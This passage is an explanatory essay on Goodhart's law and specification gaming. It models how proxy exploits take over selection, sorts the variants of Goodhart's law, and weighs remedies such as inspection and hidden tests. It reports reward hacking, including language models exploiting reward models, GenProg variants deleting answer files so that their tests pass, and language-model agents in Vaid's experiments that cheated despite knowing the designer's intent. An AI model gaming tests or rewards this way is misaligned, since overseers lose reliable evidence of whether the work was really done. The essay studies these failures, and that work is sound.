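Stricter selection widens the difference, but the goal keeps improving. Selecting the top 1% on the goal itself would have gained 2.67, so selecting on the imperfect proxy loses a fifth of the possible gain. Fewer than one in a thousand of the selected candidates would be below average on the goal. Eicher's formula gives a much higher rate at the same correlation, one harmful belief in five, because it counts every belief with a positive signal, however weak. Offspring that are not exact copies may keep only part of the gain.

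Now suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidates use a trick that gives them a score of 5 on the proxy, higher than any candidate that doesn't use it, and −2 on the goal. The top 100 candidates on the proxy each produce 100 exact copies.

| Generation | Share of exploits | Average on the proxy | Average on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After one round of selection | 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
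| After two rounds | 100% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

In the first round, exploits fill 10 of the 100 parent places, and the best of the other candidates fill the remaining 90. In the second round, there are 1,000 exploits, and they fill all 100 places.

The 10 exploits lower the starting correlation between the proxy and the goal only from 0.80 to 0.78, so a designer who checked the proxy on the whole population would have found little wrong with it. The first round also improves the goal. In Price's terms, the covariance between number of offspring and the goal is +1.7 in the first round and −3.7 in the second, while the average score rises in both.

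An exploit doesn't need a large lead. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies from a language model:

| Reply | Original probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The original model's replies have an average acceptability of 0.74. A model that always gives the reply with the highest reward has an acceptability of 0.4, and its reward is only 0.02 higher than that of the best reply.

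The bell-curve proxy and the proxy with a rare exploit differ in how large the error in a score can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how common very large errors are. When errors follow a bell curve, as in the first example, a very high score usually requires both a good candidate and some luck. When huge errors are more common than hugely good candidates, the highest scores come mostly from the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if optimising too far is useless and strong if it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds the "benign" case, in which hugely good candidates are more common than huge errors and optimisation stays useful.

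*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains two related theorems about agents that maximise a proxy. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. The second is that, under some conditions, some proxy with little information still improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". In the example with 10 exploits, one round of selection is the right amount and two is too much, but the designer can't tell from the average score when to stop.

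### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal.

In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score. Examples are the top-1% calculation and the walkers that reproduced because their terrain was easy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest variant to beat, because statistics can estimate how much of a high score is error. In the top-1% calculation, a designer who sees an average of 2.67 on the proxy should expect 2.13 on the goal. This estimate corrects the designer's expectations but changes the ranking only if some candidates' scores are noisier than others'.

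In the extremal variant, selection pushes candidates into a region where the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Krčah's somersaulting poles are an example. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that outperformed two earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. *Embedded Agency* explains that this variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

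The causal variant arises when somebody intervenes on a proxy instead of only selecting by it. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes the grades, which teaches the pupils nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that may learn to favour length because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Optimising for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

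The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Exploits that tamper with a test fit this scheme badly. The GenProg variant that deleted the answer files did much the same as the teacher who changes grades. But the case isn't causal, because the designer didn't do the tampering, or adversarial, because the program had no goals. Extremal is probably the best label, because selection reached programs for which a perfect score no longer meant correct output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial" more loosely, for a model that actively manipulates the proxy, and describes its own models as too weak for that, although random edits had deleted GenProg's answer files years earlier.

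The same case raises doubts about a newer classification. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort exploits by what they act on: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment, which includes test files and logs. They describe an escalation from the first to the last as models become more capable, but GenProg's variants reached the last stage without any such capability. Greater ability may make tampering more frequent and more deliberate, but a blind search can also tamper with files by chance if it can access them.

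### Where each remedy worked

| Remedy | Where it worked | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the score or simulator | Sims's settling phase; the sixth test for the web server | Krčah's second jumping score; the carbon atoms; GenProg after the audit |
| Varying the tests | Shuffled food and poison; realistic noise for Khepera robots | Ofria's organisms, which it only slowed |
| Hiding the tests | Held-out tests that exposed overfitted patches | Agent 114, which could not see the checking code |
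| Tracking lineages | Ofria's organisms | Living bacteria, which nobody can monitor one by one |
| Inspection | Krčah's poles; agent 114 | Soft robots whose vibration resembles an ordinary bounce |
| Diversity | Novelty search in the hard maze | The maze with missing outer walls |
| Selecting groups | Muir's hens; robots that signalled where food was | Beetles that ate eggs, for anyone who wanted restraint |

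Closing a loophole works best when the search can then easily reach an intended solution. In the video game NERO, players trained evolving robots by placing walls in their way, and the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. Lehman and colleagues report that after the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls instead. GenProg's patches did not improve in the same way, because its search space contained few correct repairs.

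Varied tests help when the exploit depends on something the designer can vary, such as the order of food and poison. They don't stop candidates that pass by luck, so Ofria had to give up the separate test.

Inspection on its own has to be almost perfect. Suppose an inspector removes 90% of the exploits in each generation of 10,000 candidates. One of the original 10 gets through and leaves 100 copies. Ten of those get through and leave 1,000 copies, and 100 of those get through and fill every parent place. The takeover takes three generations instead of two. Since every exploit that passes leaves 100 copies, the inspector would have to catch more than 99% of them to make them rarer. If identical copies always get the same verdict, all the copies of a missed exploit pass too, and the takeover again takes only two generations.

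Diversity methods such as a MAP-Elites grid instead limit how many places one kind of candidate can take. But a designer who picks the highest-scoring candidate from the whole grid will still get the exploit.

Price's equation also explains what group selection does. Gardner shows that when a population consists of groups, its covariance splits into two parts. For groups of equal size,

$$\text{Cov}(w,z) = \text{Cov}(\bar{w}_g, \bar{z}_g) + \text{E}\left[\text{Cov}_g(w,z)\right]$$

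The first part compares the averages of different groups, and the second compares members of the same group. When helping lowers the helper's own fitness, the second part is negative, because helpers do worse than others in their group. The first is positive if groups with more helpers do better. The second part is zero if a breeder gives every bird in a cage the same score, or if a researcher fills each colony with clones, which have no inherited differences. This fits the results for the foraging robots, which sent misleading signals only when they were unrelated and selected individually.

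Kin selection theory divides the same covariance into the effect of an individual's own trait on its fitness and the effect of its relatives' traits. Gardner therefore regards kin selection and group selection as two descriptions of one process. On that view, the dispute over whether kinship or group selection made Muir's hens gentle is partly about which description to use.

Neither way of dividing the total makes the group's score a good proxy. Lehman and colleagues quote the first rule of biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory, "you get what you select for". The beetle populations selected for having few adults are an example of this rule.

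### What the anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from more than 90 submissions and call the collection "greatest hits". They group 11 of the 27 stories in the first version as cases of bugs or badly chosen scores. The other 16 are unexpected but valid results, or parallels with living things. Krakovna's list of specification gaming includes only failures. Neither source can be used to calculate a rate, because the total number of experiments is unknown; 90 stories could come from a few hundred experiments or a hundred thousand.

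Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues point out that by convention a paper reports the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. They suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, but such a survey would depend on memory and on what each person had expected.

A few studies counted successes as well as failures, and their failure rates range from zero, in some of Vesper's settings, to 95% of the GenProg patches that passed their tests. The studies count different things, so averaging their figures would be meaningless. The rate appears to depend on the combination of task, evaluator and search method.

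The chance that an exploit appears also depends on how many candidates the search tries. If one random candidate in a million would use a certain trick, the trick has about a 15% chance of appearing among 165,000 independent candidates and is almost certain to appear among 40 million. Real candidates inherit from each other, so these figures are only a guide. But a fitness function that has never failed in small experiments may still fail in a large one.

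### Whose fact is an exploit?

Whether a behaviour counts as an exploit might depend on the observer, as surprise does. Lehman and colleagues describe two similar behaviours but judge them in opposite ways. In an experiment by Grabowski and colleagues, digital organisms earned points for following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One organism evolved to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues call this solution elegant, but they say Ellefsen's alternating networks evaded the research question.

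Both behaviours relied on a regularity in the test. The alternating networks failed when the order changed, and the step-counter would presumably stop in the wrong place on a trail of a different length. Reading an organism's code can reveal that it counts, but whether counting is an exploit depends on the goal of the experiment. The two behaviours are judged differently because Ellefsen's team wanted to study learning, which alternation made unnecessary, while the step-counter did what Grabowski's team had asked for.

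Whether a behaviour is an exploit doesn't depend on whether anyone expected it. Someone who has watched a hundred simulated creatures fall over instead of walking will expect the next one to fall too, but the fall will still be an exploit. Surprising behaviour can also be valid. When Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a signal-routing problem, it produced solutions that seemed to contain too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected an error in the scoring, but they tested every possible case and found that the solutions were correct.

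People sometimes state part of a goal only after seeing the result. Nobody had set a maximum thickness for the lenses, but any optical engineer would have rejected a 20-metre lens if asked beforehand, so the limit was already part of the goal. Other cases are less clear. In 1997, students at the University of Texas held a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One evolved player learned to open with a move so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory while enlarging the board, crashed and forfeited. This was an exploit if the purpose was to produce good play, but a fair victory if any program that beat the others deserved to win. Both readings are reasonable because the students could use any technique they liked.

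The language-model agents that cheated in Vaid's experiments had been told in their instructions what the designer wanted. Ofria's organisms had no such information, so although both behaviours were exploits, it makes sense to ask only of Vaid's agents whether they understood that they were breaking a rule.
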